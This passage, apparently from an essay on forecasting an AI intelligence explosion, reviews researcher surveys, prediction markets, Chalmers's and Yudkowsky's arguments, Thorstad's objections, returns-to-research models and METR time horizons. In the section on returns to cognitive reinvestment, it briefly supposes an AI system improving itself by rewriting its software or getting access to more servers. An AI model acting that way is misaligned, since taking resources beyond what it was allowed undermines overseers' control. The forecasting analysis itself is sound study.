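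Kurzweil has made many more dated predictions, and Armstrong and Sotala think forecasters like him deserve credit for it, because other people can check intermediate predictions long before the main one comes due. They write that his prediction that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029 needs no interpretation, whereas anyone checking the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's "Omega point" of 2040 would first have to work out what counts as one. They and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh later examined Kurzweil's predictions from *The Age of Spiritual Machines* as one of five case studies in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*. They concluded from these that experts are generally overconfident and that explicit models do better than expert judgement.

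A good grade for Kurzweil's past forecasts would give his singularity date only limited support. Many of his forecasts about devices test only his claim that hardware keeps getting cheaper and faster, and that would be nearly as likely even if nobody ever found the software for machine intelligence. A bad grade would weaken the case for his date more than a good one would strengthen it, because it would suggest that he misjudges even near-term developments.

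### What AI researchers say in surveys

The 95 predictions came from people who had chosen to publish them. A survey can also reach researchers who would never have volunteered a date. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025) reports an early survey of this kind, carried out in 2012 and 2013. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by some time between 2040 and 2050.

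Grace has led four larger surveys and explains their methods in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. In 2023 her team wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", so that people with strong views about its dangers would not be especially likely to reply. She paid respondents and sent many reminders. 15% took part, which is about normal for a survey of this size, and nearly all of them finished it.

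Researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were less likely than average to respond, and those who did respond expected human-level AI earlier. The survey's date is therefore probably a little too late for the group it was meant to represent. Few respondents specialised in the subject, with only 10.3% calling the social impact of smarter-than-human machines a particular interest.

AI Impacts published its fourth survey in September 2026, more than 18 months after collecting the answers in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the team sent 19,874 invitations, received 2,052 replies (10%) and analysed 1,580 of them. The team thinks it probably reached too few people at the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues it recruits from.

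Every survey put the central question in two ways. Some respondents gave dates for AI Impacts' "high-level machine intelligence", meaning AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers without help. Others gave dates for "full automation of labor", when machines could do the same for any occupation. The two questions sound almost equivalent, since an occupation consists of tasks. The median answers were decades apart:

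| Date of answers | Respondents | Every task | All occupations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the gap can't come from asking different kinds of researchers. Some respondents may have been thinking of employers who are slow to adopt machines, or of jobs that people would want to keep for humans, although the question was only about what machines could do. Portfolio reports that the surveyors can't fully explain the gap. Rewording the question moves the answer by more than half a century, which would be very strange if researchers had a settled forecast.

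The form of the answer has a smaller effect. AI Impacts asked some people for the year in which the probability would reach 50%, and others for the probability by a given year. Framing of this kind can shift an estimate by 10 to 15 years, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models mostly drafted and human researchers checked. Each respondent supplies three pairs of a year and a probability, so an analyst also has to choose how to fit a curve to those points and how to merge the curves of people who disagree, as Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*. If someone gives a 90% chance by 2090, the analyst can't tell from that answer whether the other 10% means later or never.

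These problems matter less for changes over time, because AI Impacts has kept the wording almost identical. In 2016, the median forecast for when AI could do every task was 2061, 45 years away. In December 2024, it was 18 years away. Eight years of that 27-year drop are the time that passed between the surveys, and the other 19 are because respondents gave an earlier date.

Most of that change happened in the fourteen months between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. AI Impacts also expanded its survey from two publication venues to six in that time, so a different mix of respondents may account for some of the change. The rest suggests that something surprised researchers. A forecaster who keeps revising in the same direction should ask why the earlier forecasts didn't allow for those revisions. The next survey may well produce a date before 2042, but if researchers already expect that, they should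 give the earlier date now.

### Panels and prediction sites

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel of AI experts every month. For comparison, it asks the same questions of the public and of superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting competitions. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the survey of April and May 2026, in which the median date for AGI was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

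Those dates are for an AI system that outperforms 90% of human professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of a person. They also assume that AGI will arrive before 2100, to which both groups gave a median probability of 80%. Without that assumption, the experts' forecasts imply only about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80%). Interpolating between the dates they gave puts their overall chance at 50% in the late 2050s.

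The Institute asked panelists when more than half of them would agree that AGI exists, so they were also predicting one another's opinions. That agreement could come well after the first AGI. In the October survey by Cybernews, which used a looser definition, 22.3% of researchers said that AGI already existed. Majority agreement might take years longer, even if the technology did not advance.

Questions that ask experts to predict how panelists will answer are easy to misreport. Critics pointed out that the Forecasting Research Institute had presented one result from an earlier survey as a 23% probability of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. According to the Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the corrected wording was that the average expert expected 23% of panelists to say that the rapid scenario was the closest match. An expert who was sure that progress would be middling, but expected 23% of panelists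 to misjudge it, could have given the same answer.

Panelists also rated how much AI will have changed society by 2040, on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 9 is comparable to agriculture and level 10 to the rise of humans, both of which are on Hanson's list of growth modes. On average, experts gave level 9 a 24% chance and level 10 an 11% chance. The combined 35% is high, and this was the closest the survey came to asking about a singularity. The same experts gave AGI by 2039 a median chance of only about 20%. Averages and medians aren't exactly comparable, but either many panelists think AI can match the impact of farming before it can do every office job, or they didn't check one answer against the other.

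Forecasters on Metaculus expect AGI much sooner. Sarma and colleagues report that Metaculus forecasts for two versions of general AI went from about 50 years away to about five, even where the definition included robotics. In July 2026 the median forecast was August 2028 for "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for the first general AI system, each with at least 1,800 forecasters. The gap between 2032 and 2050 is partly due to different definitions, since the Institute's panelists were estimating when a majority would agree that a system beats most professionals in every office occupation. Metaculus forecasters also choose to take part, and people who expect AGI soon may be more likely to do so.

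Small specialist groups revise their dates even faster. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a November 2026 update by the AI Futures Project titled *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*. The "after all" suggests that the group had moved away from 2027 and then returned to it. Unlike most of the dates above, this one is for the explosion itself, and people will be able to check it soon enough to learn from the result.

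### From next year's benchmarks to mid-century

Forecasters have lately been too cautious about AI. In April 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's panelists predicted the length of the longest software tasks that any AI system would complete with 80% success by the end of the year. Length is measured by the time a skilled person needs. The record was an hour and a half, and the experts' median prediction was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the evaluation organisation METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model. That was already above the public's median prediction of 3 hours and close to the superforecasters' 3.5. The Institute says in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

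An older set of forecasts points the same way. Participants in the Institute's 2022 tournament, where AI experts and superforecasters disagreed widely about extinction, also forecast whether AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) reports that experts had given this a probability of 8.6% and superforecasters 2.3%. Taken alone, the result favours the experts by almost 4 to 1, though both groups had thought it unlikely.

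Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and AI company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. His rule of thumb is that what leaders promised in six months took six to 18 months. Company leaders benefit from predicting fast progress, so their relative accuracy is a reason not to dismiss a forecast just because the forecaster gains from it. Todd had argued in 2025 for a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and he includes himself among those who underestimated progress.

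Whether we should infer that mid-century dates are also too late depends on how forecasters arrived at them. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 with people who expected it later. Both groups predicted 2025 benchmark scores about equally well, and the later group's small advantage could have been chance.

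Epoch AI's explanation is that people can agree about next year's benchmark scores but disagree about what the scores mean. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who co-founded Mechanize and expects AGI to take decades, disagree in this way. If Erdil thinks that high scores can coexist with large gaps in ability, faster progress on benchmarks gives him little reason to change his date, but someone who got a date of 2050 by extrapolating benchmark scores should change it a lot.

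Nobody has tested forecasting skill over such long periods. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and her colleagues, in which superforecasters looking 300 days ahead did as well as ordinary forecasters looking 60 days ahead. This is an impressive advantage, but 2050 is about 29 times as far away as 300 days. Even over three years the advantage seems to shrink. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, so the results do not yet show whose estimate of extinction to trust.

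AI systems may soon make good short-range forecasts easy to get. One won the seasonal Metaculus Cup in September 2026, and two others placed second and fifth. Developers can restrict a system to the information available on some past date and have it forecast events that have since happened, which provides far more feedback than any human forecaster gets. But this method works only with questions whose answers people already know. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* says that forecasters still need to learn how these systems' performance declines on less conventional questions. About a year earlier, the Institute had found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the stock market. Most forecasts of the singularity are also conditional, at least on nobody stopping AI research.

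### Many answers from few sources

The 1,580 researchers in AI Impacts' latest survey were all trying to estimate the same thing, and they had read many of the same papers and tried the same chatbots. Their answers are therefore less independent than those in a poll of voters, which is informative partly because each voter decides separately. Surveying more researchers would make the median a more precise measure of opinion in the field, but it would not correct an error they all share.

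They may also have seen one another's answers. Grace mentions that her invitations included links to past surveys. She was addressing the worry that the links would alert people to questions about extinction, which she thinks unlikely. But a researcher with no firm view who knows that colleagues said 2047 last time could easily start from that date. The Institute's panelists have to consider their colleagues' views even more directly, since their AGI question requires them to guess what the rest of the panel will think.

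Sarma and colleagues find it significant that surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved toward earlier dates. They call these methods independent, which seems overstated. The same few AI releases could have moved all three, and Metaculus forecasters can read the surveys and models before they answer. The agreement is some evidence for earlier dates, but much weaker evidence than three independent forecasts would be.

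Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions. The data evidently leave plenty of room for judgement, so a median forecast partly reflects the forecasters' assumptions.

Grace sees little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable, but she defends the surveys because they show that some people who work in AI worry about it, which people used to deny. That finding holds however bad the respondents are at forecasting. Surveys can also show whether researchers think human-level AI is possible. Only 3.9% of researchers in the Cybernews survey called AGI impossible, so a sceptic who dismisses the idea can't claim to speak for the field.

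The surveys should change our estimate of the date only slightly. Suppose that researchers would have a 70% chance of giving a median before 2050 if human-level AI were going to arrive by then, and a 50% chance if it were not, because recent progress would excite them in either case. A median before 2050 then has a likelihood ratio of 1.4, which raises a 50% credence in arrival by that date to 58%.

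Expert opinion provides much less evidence about an intelligence explosion, because surveyors have mostly asked when AI will match people and seldom what happens next. Müller and Bostrom did ask, and their respondents expected superintelligence within 30 years of high-level machine intelligence, which is consistent with either a sudden explosion or a slow climb. In the Cybernews survey, 26.2% of researchers said that AI capable of improving itself with little human help already exists, 21.4% expected it within two years, and 35% expected it in three to 25 years. With answers this far apart, the researchers probably disagree about what counts as self-improvement as well as about how fast AI is advancing.

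## Arguments from the mechanism of self-improvement

People who expect an intelligence explosion usually argue that AI systems will do AI research, that this research will produce better AI systems, and that those systems will do the research faster. This argument could support a forecast even if history held no precedent and every survey were unreliable. But whether this process leads to an explosion or a modest speed-up depends on numbers that researchers have only begun to estimate.

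### Reasoning from causes that have changed

A trend results from a set of causes, so it may stop holding when those causes change. In the 1970s, the economist Robert Lucas argued that relationships in past data can break down once a government bases policy on them, because people adjust to the new policy. Yudkowsky (2013) uses this critique to argue against the outside view in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. His weak inside view is meant for cases where the causes have changed and a forecaster has to reason from the new ones.

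His opening example is the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite bricks that Enrico Fermi's team tested in Chicago in December 1942. Whether the reaction could sustain itself depended on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron in the pile produced. The team pulled out a neutron-absorbing rod in stages, and after each pull the neutron count rose and then levelled off. Fermi knew that k was about to pass 1 and predicted that after the next pull the count would keep climbing, whereas extrapolating from the earlier counts would have suggested that it would level off again. The count doubled every two minutes until the team shut the pile down 28 minutes later, roughly a 16,000-fold increase.

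k was only 1.0006, and the rise was slow because about 0.6% of the neutrons came late, from the decay of fission products. If k had reached 1.0006 without those late neutrons, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second, and the same increase would have taken 1.4 seconds. Fermi could tell these cases apart because he understood uranium atoms. Yudkowsky warns that nobody understands the algorithms of intelligence nearly as well, and he doesn't claim that intelligence behaves like uranium. He thinks a forecaster can still ask the rougher question of whether self-improvement would die out, continue steadily or run away.

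### Chalmers's argument, premise by premise

Chalmers argues separately that people will build human-level AI, that it will lead to the smarter AI+, and that AI+ will lead to the far smarter AI++. He gives two reasons for the first claim. One is that the brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The other is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster. Neither reason implies a date for human-level AI, and Chalmers conceded in 2010 that every approach to AI had proved surprisingly difficult.

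The step from AI to AI+ depends on how people build the first human-level system. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to produce systems that are more intelligent. Copying a brain may not be extendible, because a more accurate copy isn't smarter than the original, whereas machine learning probably is, because people can improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer. Today's leading systems come from machine learning, so this step looks stronger now than it did when he wrote.

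For the last step, suppose that the first AI+ is more intelligent than its designers by some margin. Chalmers argues that it can design a system more intelligent than itself by at least the same margin, that this system can do the same, and so on. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the one before, the 49th is more than 100 times as intelligent as the first AI+'s designers.

This reasoning relies on Chalmers's proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. In his example of how the thesis could fail, a 10% gain in intelligence leads to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Those gains compound to no more than about 21%, no matter how many generations follow. Good's original reasoning doesn't distinguish between the two cases, because in both of them every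 machine can design a better machine than itself.

Chalmers supports the thesis mainly by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. He considers the difference in their design abilities small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person would have designed nothing important. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, David Thorstad (2024) objects that this is a single case from the beginning of computing, before anyone had made the easy discoveries. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers, and that Turing's machines may not have been able to design anything. These objections seem right. The example is weak evidence about the second generation of self-improving machines and almost no evidence about much later ones, such as the fortieth.

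The argument does not require intelligence to be a single quantity. Chalmers shows that it works equally well for programming ability, as long as better programmers can create still better ones. But one would then have to check whether other abilities rise with it. A system could become extraordinarily good at programming without becoming much better at science or at negotiating peace, and the explosion in programming ability would then matter less.

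Chalmers qualifies every step with "absent defeaters." He doesn't count everything that prevents a singularity as a defeater, because the conclusion would then be trivially true. He thought the most likely defeaters were motivational, such as a ban on the research or AI systems that don't want successors. When he discussed a ban with cadets and staff at West Point, they doubted that the United States would impose one, because a foreign power might then build AI+ first.

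Resource shortages are harder to classify. Chalmers admits that a shortage could either stop systems from using their ability or show that they never had it. If AI researchers had plenty of good ideas but too few chips to test them, his defenders and critics could disagree about whether the shortage was a defeater or a refutation.

### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

Yudkowsky treats the proportionality thesis as a question about the return on cognitive reinvestment, which Häggström thought arguments about the singularity had yet to explain. Yudkowsky describes three possible answers, using k loosely, as he did for the reactor.

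If k is below 1, the result would be an "intelligence fizzle". Many problems in computer science require exponentially more computing power for linear gains in performance. Suppose a system's return is the base-10 logarithm of the work it puts in. A million units of work then yield 6, and adding those 6 units to the million raises the yield only to 6.000003. Engineers might build a machine as clever as von Neumann and find that a million copies achieved little more than a single copy.

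If k were slightly above 1, AI would speed up growth gradually. The world economy has grown roughly exponentially for decades by reinvesting what it produces, and no single AI system would matter much compared with billions of people. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to Hanson. Hanson still forecasts that the economy will eventually double every month to a year, so the gradual transition would end in growth far faster than today's.

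Yudkowsky expects k to be well above 1. He argues that evolution didn't need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so large gains in intelligence did not become drastically harder. Humans then invented farming, science and computers, but couldn't use them to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. An AI system could make equivalent improvements to itself, for example by rewriting its software or getting access to more servers.

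All three sets of observations can be true at once, so none of them settles the question. The economy grew steadily in a world where nobody could manufacture researchers. The fossil comparison, which Yudkowsky calls "incredibly oversimplified", covers only a few species, and what was easy for evolution may be hard for engineers. He therefore proposed that each side write down an explicit curve relating investment to return, so that they could use historical facts to rule some out. He left this as an open problem and doubted that anyone could predict when an intelligence explosion would happen.

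### Thorstad's case against sustained growth

Thorstad grants that machines may approach human intelligence. But he gives five reasons against the claim that they would then keep improving at an accelerating rate until they were orders of magnitude more intelligent than people.

In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, machine intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad first argues that a claim this large starts with a low credence and needs correspondingly strong evidence. This objection is fair to Bostrom's model, but it is weaker against a forecast of ten years of progress in one year. People who disagree about reference classes will also disagree about how low the credence should start.

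Thorstad's best-documented reason is that good ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easily fooled fish near the surface are caught first. Each billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of research on computer chips fell eighteenfold. Thorstad adds that AI systems doing research would face the same difficulty, because the problems get harder no matter who works on them. These figures make constant returns implausible, but they don't rule out an intelligence explosion, because the number of AI systems doing research might grow faster than ideas get harder to find.

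Bottlenecks could also slow the process. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of an algorithm but not the remaining tenth, the whole algorithm can become at most ten times faster. Thorstad thinks one such obstacle is enough to slow self-improvement, and he is probably right that some would remain. But a tenfold limit would still allow a decade of progress each year, which many people would call an explosion.

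Physical limits are the least controversial of his reasons. Some transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and chip factories cost billions of dollars. These are good grounds for expecting growth to stop, though they don't establish at what level.

Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, in which exponential growth in computing power brought at best linear gains in performance. The number of transistors on the best chips grew about 33 million-fold, from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, and he doubts that computers became that much more intelligent.

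How strong that argument is depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. Toby Ord of the University of Oxford explains in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that the Elo ratings used to measure chess strength are logarithmic. Every additional 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by ten, so the same progress is linear in ratings and exponential in odds. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) uses this point against believers in the singularity, since exponential growth in intelligence becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Chalmers concedes that a change of scale can break his argument too. For an intelligence explosion, the useful scale measures how much AI research a system can do, which chess ratings don't.

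### A weaker claim that is easier to defend

*Rebooting the Singularity*, by Davidson and a co-author, answers critics such as Thorstad by distinguishing between a weak and a strong version of the hypothesis. It argues that the weak version would be nearly as worrying for AI safety, and that the arguments for it are more convincing and the objections less so. It also defends the strong growth assumptions, using evidence from machine learning and a mathematical model. The abstract of a talk, *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, similarly calls the most extreme scenarios highly improbable but finds it credible that recursive self-improvement could change AI capabilities within a short time in ways that matter for safety.

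This reply makes a concession by defending only a shorter burst of growth. Thorstad was arguing against growth over many orders of magnitude, and his arguments about physical limits and extraordinary claims apply much less to a shorter burst. He also allows that falling research productivity may not be a severe threat to progress "a hop, skip or jump beyond current knowledge". The two sides may therefore disagree less than their titles suggest. But evidence for a short burst is not evidence for Chalmers's AI++, so a forecaster can't apply a credence in the first to the second. Bottlenecks are a problem for both versions.

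### The standard model of self-improving research

According to Thorstad, Bostrom wrote the rate of improvement as a fraction, with the design effort on top and the difficulty of further improvement below. Economists who study innovation use a more explicit version, in which the difficulty depends on how far the technology has already come. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Alan Chan, Hinton, Pachocki and their co-authors apply it to AI software:

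dA/dt = A^(1 − β) × E^λ

A is the quality of the software and E is the research effort. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate:

growth rate = E^λ / A^β

λ (lambda) measures the returns to effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.5, they make progress only 41% faster, perhaps because they duplicate one another's work. β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, a team of fixed size grows the software half as fast, in percentage terms, once the software is twice as good. A fixed number of human researchers would therefore see progress slow down, as Thorstad expects.

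Full automation makes E depend on A. Suppose that better software halves the computing power that an AI researcher needs. The same chips can then run twice as many of them, so E = kA, where k is now just a constant and not Yudkowsky's multiplication factor. Substituting this into the equation gives

dA/dt = cA^(1 + λ − β)

with c = k^λ. The growth rate is now cA^(λ − β). If λ is larger than β, it rises as the software improves. The returns ratio, r = λ/β, expresses the same condition: progress accelerates if r is above 1, stays steady if r is exactly 1, and slows if r is below 1.

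When a technology improves at a steady rate, the returns ratio r is the number of times the technology doubles for each doubling of research effort. Thorstad's figures for computer chips give an example. If chips doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, they doubled about 21 times. Research effort had to rise eighteenfold to sustain this, which is a little over four doublings, so r is about 5.

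So the history of chips, which Thorstad cites as a prime example of ideas getting harder to find, would have been explosive if chips could have done the research on chips. Falling research productivity is therefore compatible with an explosion. Whether one occurs depends on how fast productivity falls compared with how fast the technology can add researchers. The example doesn't show that AI software has a similar ratio. Chan and colleagues also note that estimates of this kind count spending on equipment as well as labour, which makes r higher than it would be for labour alone.

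The model leaves out increases in the intelligence of each AI researcher, which Good and Chalmers thought essential. Ord points out that when A stands for efficiency, the equation describes an explosion only in the amount of AI labour. He regards this as something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on their intelligence. Chan and colleagues also apply the equation to systems that become more capable, by assuming that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to capability. They call this assumption "potentially questionable", and it may fail if one brilliant researcher can do work that even a million mediocre ones cannot.

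### Estimates of the returns ratio

Chan and colleagues take their numbers from Ho and Whitfill, who used historical data from three subfields of AI research. The central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% intervals are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71, and 1.07 to 3.21. Two of the three include values below 1, which would mean no acceleration.

Averaged over the subfields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01. Each doubling of software quality then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, and the next doubling takes 76% as long. Chan and colleagues start from an estimate that software progress alone now doubles the efficiency of AI training every 4.5 months. Growth becomes ten times faster after about 8.5 doublings. They round this up to nine and add the shrinking intervals:

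4.5 + 3.4 + 2.6 + … ≈ 17 months

After that, a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. Infinitely many doublings would take 19 months in total, but Chan and colleagues treat infinite progress as a sign that the model has broken down.

The result is very sensitive to r. The next table shows how long the software would take to improve about a thousandfold (ten doublings) for different values of r, with β fixed at 1.01 and the first doubling at 4.5 months.

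| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 152% | 47 years |
| 0.7 | 123% | 11 years |
| 1 | 100% | 3.8 years |
| 1.2 | 87% | 2.2 years |
| 1.39 | 76% | 1.5 years |
| 1.9 | 53% | 10 months |

The widest of the three intervals covers every row, so a forecaster who fully accepted the model still could not tell from that interval alone whether a thousandfold improvement would take most of a lifetime or less than a year.

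The average λ of 1.40 is also odd, because it implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Ord notes that economists usually assume λ is at most 1, because researchers who work at the same time get in one another's way. One possible explanation is that computing power grew alongside the number of researchers, and the estimates credited the researchers with some of its effects. Chan and colleagues warn that this would make r too high for a period in which the supply of chips grew slowly.

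Capping λ at 1 and leaving β at 1.01 would put r just below 1, and the acceleration would disappear. That is probably too harsh, since re-estimating the model with a lower λ would probably give a lower β as well. If r stayed at 1.39 with λ at 1, β would be 0.72 and each doubling would take 82% as long as the last, so progress would still accelerate, though more slowly.

Other problems could push the estimate either way. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the people who had published papers in a field, which misses contributions from neighbouring fields. Most estimates exclude improvements made after a model's initial training, so they may understate the returns. They also measure how efficiently companies can train AI systems, but the number of AI researchers a company can run depends more directly on how efficiently it can use trained systems.

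Chan and colleagues calculate that OpenAI's computers can generate about 10 trillion tokens, or short pieces of text, a day. On a set of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens to do what would take a person a working day. At that rate, the computers could do the work of about 20 million researchers, with a plausible range of 2 million to 200 million, if expert-level systems need no more computing power to run than today's.

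This figure takes the model far beyond any conditions in which economists have tested it. If 20 million AI researchers replaced 5,000 equally good people, a λ of 1.40 would make progress about 110,000 times faster overnight. Nobody forecasts that, and Chan and colleagues avoid it by starting their calculation at today's pace. They acknowledge that economists have checked such models only against growth of a few percent a year, and that the models may fail for extremely large amounts of labour.

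### Why the length of the loop matters

Ord also writes r, but for the whole exponent 1 + λ − β. His exponent equals β(r − 1) + 1, where r is the returns ratio. With λ at 1.40 and β at 1.01, both numbers come to 1.39, which makes them easy to confuse. They agree only because β is almost 1. If λ were 1 and β were 0.5, the returns ratio would be 2 and Ord's exponent would be 1.5. Growth accelerates when either number is above 1.

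In the standard equation, any exponent above 1 makes A infinite at a finite date. If A instead grew at a rate proportional to A log A, its growth would accelerate, but A would never become infinite. Ord thinks AI research could follow that pattern if each AI researcher benefits slightly from having more colleagues, so that each one's contribution is proportional to the logarithm of the number of researchers.

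Ord's more important point is about generation time, his term for how long it takes to go once around the feedback loop. In the standard equation, every improvement immediately speeds up the search for the next. In practice, researchers have to design, train and deploy a system before it can help them. Suppose each generation takes three months and squares the capability of the one before. Starting from 2, capability rises to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536 within a year. This growth is extraordinary, but capability never becomes infinite, because only finitely many generations fit into any finite period and each adds a finite amount.

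Suppose that the first generation takes three months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, as in Chalmers's speed explosion. Infinitely many generations then fit into six months, and capability would become infinite even if each generation added only one unit. Ord proves that a singularity in this mathematical sense requires the generation times to add up to a finite total and capability to grow without limit. Larger gains per generation can't make up for generation times that shrink too slowly. If the times shrink to a half, a third and a quarter of the original, and so on, their sum is infinite and no singularity occurs.

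Li and colleagues reach a compatible result by adding a delay to the standard model. Any fixed delay between making an improvement and benefiting from it prevents capability from becoming infinite in finite time, although capability still grows as an exponential of an exponential when r is above 1.

Ord thinks generation times almost certainly have a lower limit. A system can redesign the software tools around it in seconds, but those tools are a small part of what makes it a good researcher. Better initial training takes months, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-making equipment might take decades. Chan and colleagues report that a training run can last three months or more. In their calculation, the ninth doubling takes about 16 days, so several doublings would have to happen during one such run. Developers might manage this by repeatedly improving an existing model or by making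 training much faster, but nobody knows how much either method can achieve.

If generation times reach a floor, Ord expects an explosion to happen in stages. Growth would first accelerate as machines replaced people and the loop shortened. It would then settle into a new exponential trend at machine speed, and eventually flatten as the systems approached a ceiling. This makes an infinite singularity very unlikely but leaves an intelligence explosion possible. Ord notes that even a constant tenfold speed-up, with no acceleration afterward, would bring many of the same dangers.

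### What still has to be measured

Some conclusions follow from the mechanism alone. AI systems that help build better AI systems won't necessarily cause an explosion, because the gains could shrink from one generation to the next. An explosion is still possible if ideas get harder to find, because the number of AI researchers could grow fast enough to compensate. Li and colleagues show that in their model an explosion is certain when r is above 1 and impossible otherwise, and that luck in the timing of discoveries doesn't change this threshold.

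A forecaster needs measurements to say which side of the threshold AI research is on, and how far an explosion would go.

| Quantity | Why it matters | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Returns ratio | Progress accelerates only if it is above 1 | Central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9, with wide intervals |
| Computing power needed for experiments | Could stop an explosion driven by software alone | Mixed |
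| Tasks that AI systems can't do | Could limit the speed-up | Little data on which tasks these are |
| Generation time | A lower limit prevents infinite growth | Some training runs take three months or more |
| Ceiling on capability | Determines how far an explosion would go | Unknown |

Computing power may be the most important entry after the returns ratio. Chan and colleagues cite an analysis by Whitfill and Wu suggesting that software improvements alone can't produce an explosion if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Small experiments sometimes predict large-scale results well, which would relax this limit, but some methods work only at large scale. More efficient software alone wouldn't remove the limit, because it reduces the computing power needed for experiments and for the largest training runs in the same proportion.

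Ord shows that no measurement over a limited range can confirm or exclude infinite growth without strong assumptions about what happens outside that range, because returns could be high now and fall later, or the reverse. His result puts Thorstad's objection to the Turing example in mathematical form. It also applies to sceptics, since a returns ratio below 1 this year would not guarantee one below 1 after the next breakthrough. Ord still counts a measured ratio above 1 as limited evidence for an explosion and one below 1 as limited evidence against.

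Uncertainty about r also affects what kind of date a forecaster can give. When r is barely above 1, the explosion still happens, but only after an extremely long wait. Li and colleagues prove that if a forecaster can't exclude values of r arbitrarily close to 1, the average waiting time is infinite, even assuming an explosion will happen. The forecaster can still give a median date, but not a meaningful average one.

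## Measured AI progress as evidence of acceleration

Past research leaves the returns ratio too uncertain to predict whether automated AI research would speed up or slow down. A forecaster can also check whether AI progress is already getting faster and whether AI systems are the reason. Sarma and colleagues think the most relevant leading indicator of rapid gains in capability is how much AI speeds up AI research.

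AI progress can speed up without an intelligence explosion beginning. It could rise to a higher speed and stay there, for instance because developers found a better training method or because coding assistants saved time. An explosion requires each improvement to speed up the next. The two would look the same for a while, so to estimate a likelihood ratio, a forecaster has to judge roughly how probable the evidence would be if AI had become a very useful research tool but no explosion were coming.

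### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt a set of tasks, and times the successful attempts. AI agents then attempt the same tasks several times each. Finally, METR fits a curve to each system's results, which gives the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t:

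P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50% horizon, the task length at which a system has a 50% chance of success, and β measures how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). If β is 0.6, for example, a system with a 50% horizon of 12 hours has an 80% horizon of about 1.2 hours.

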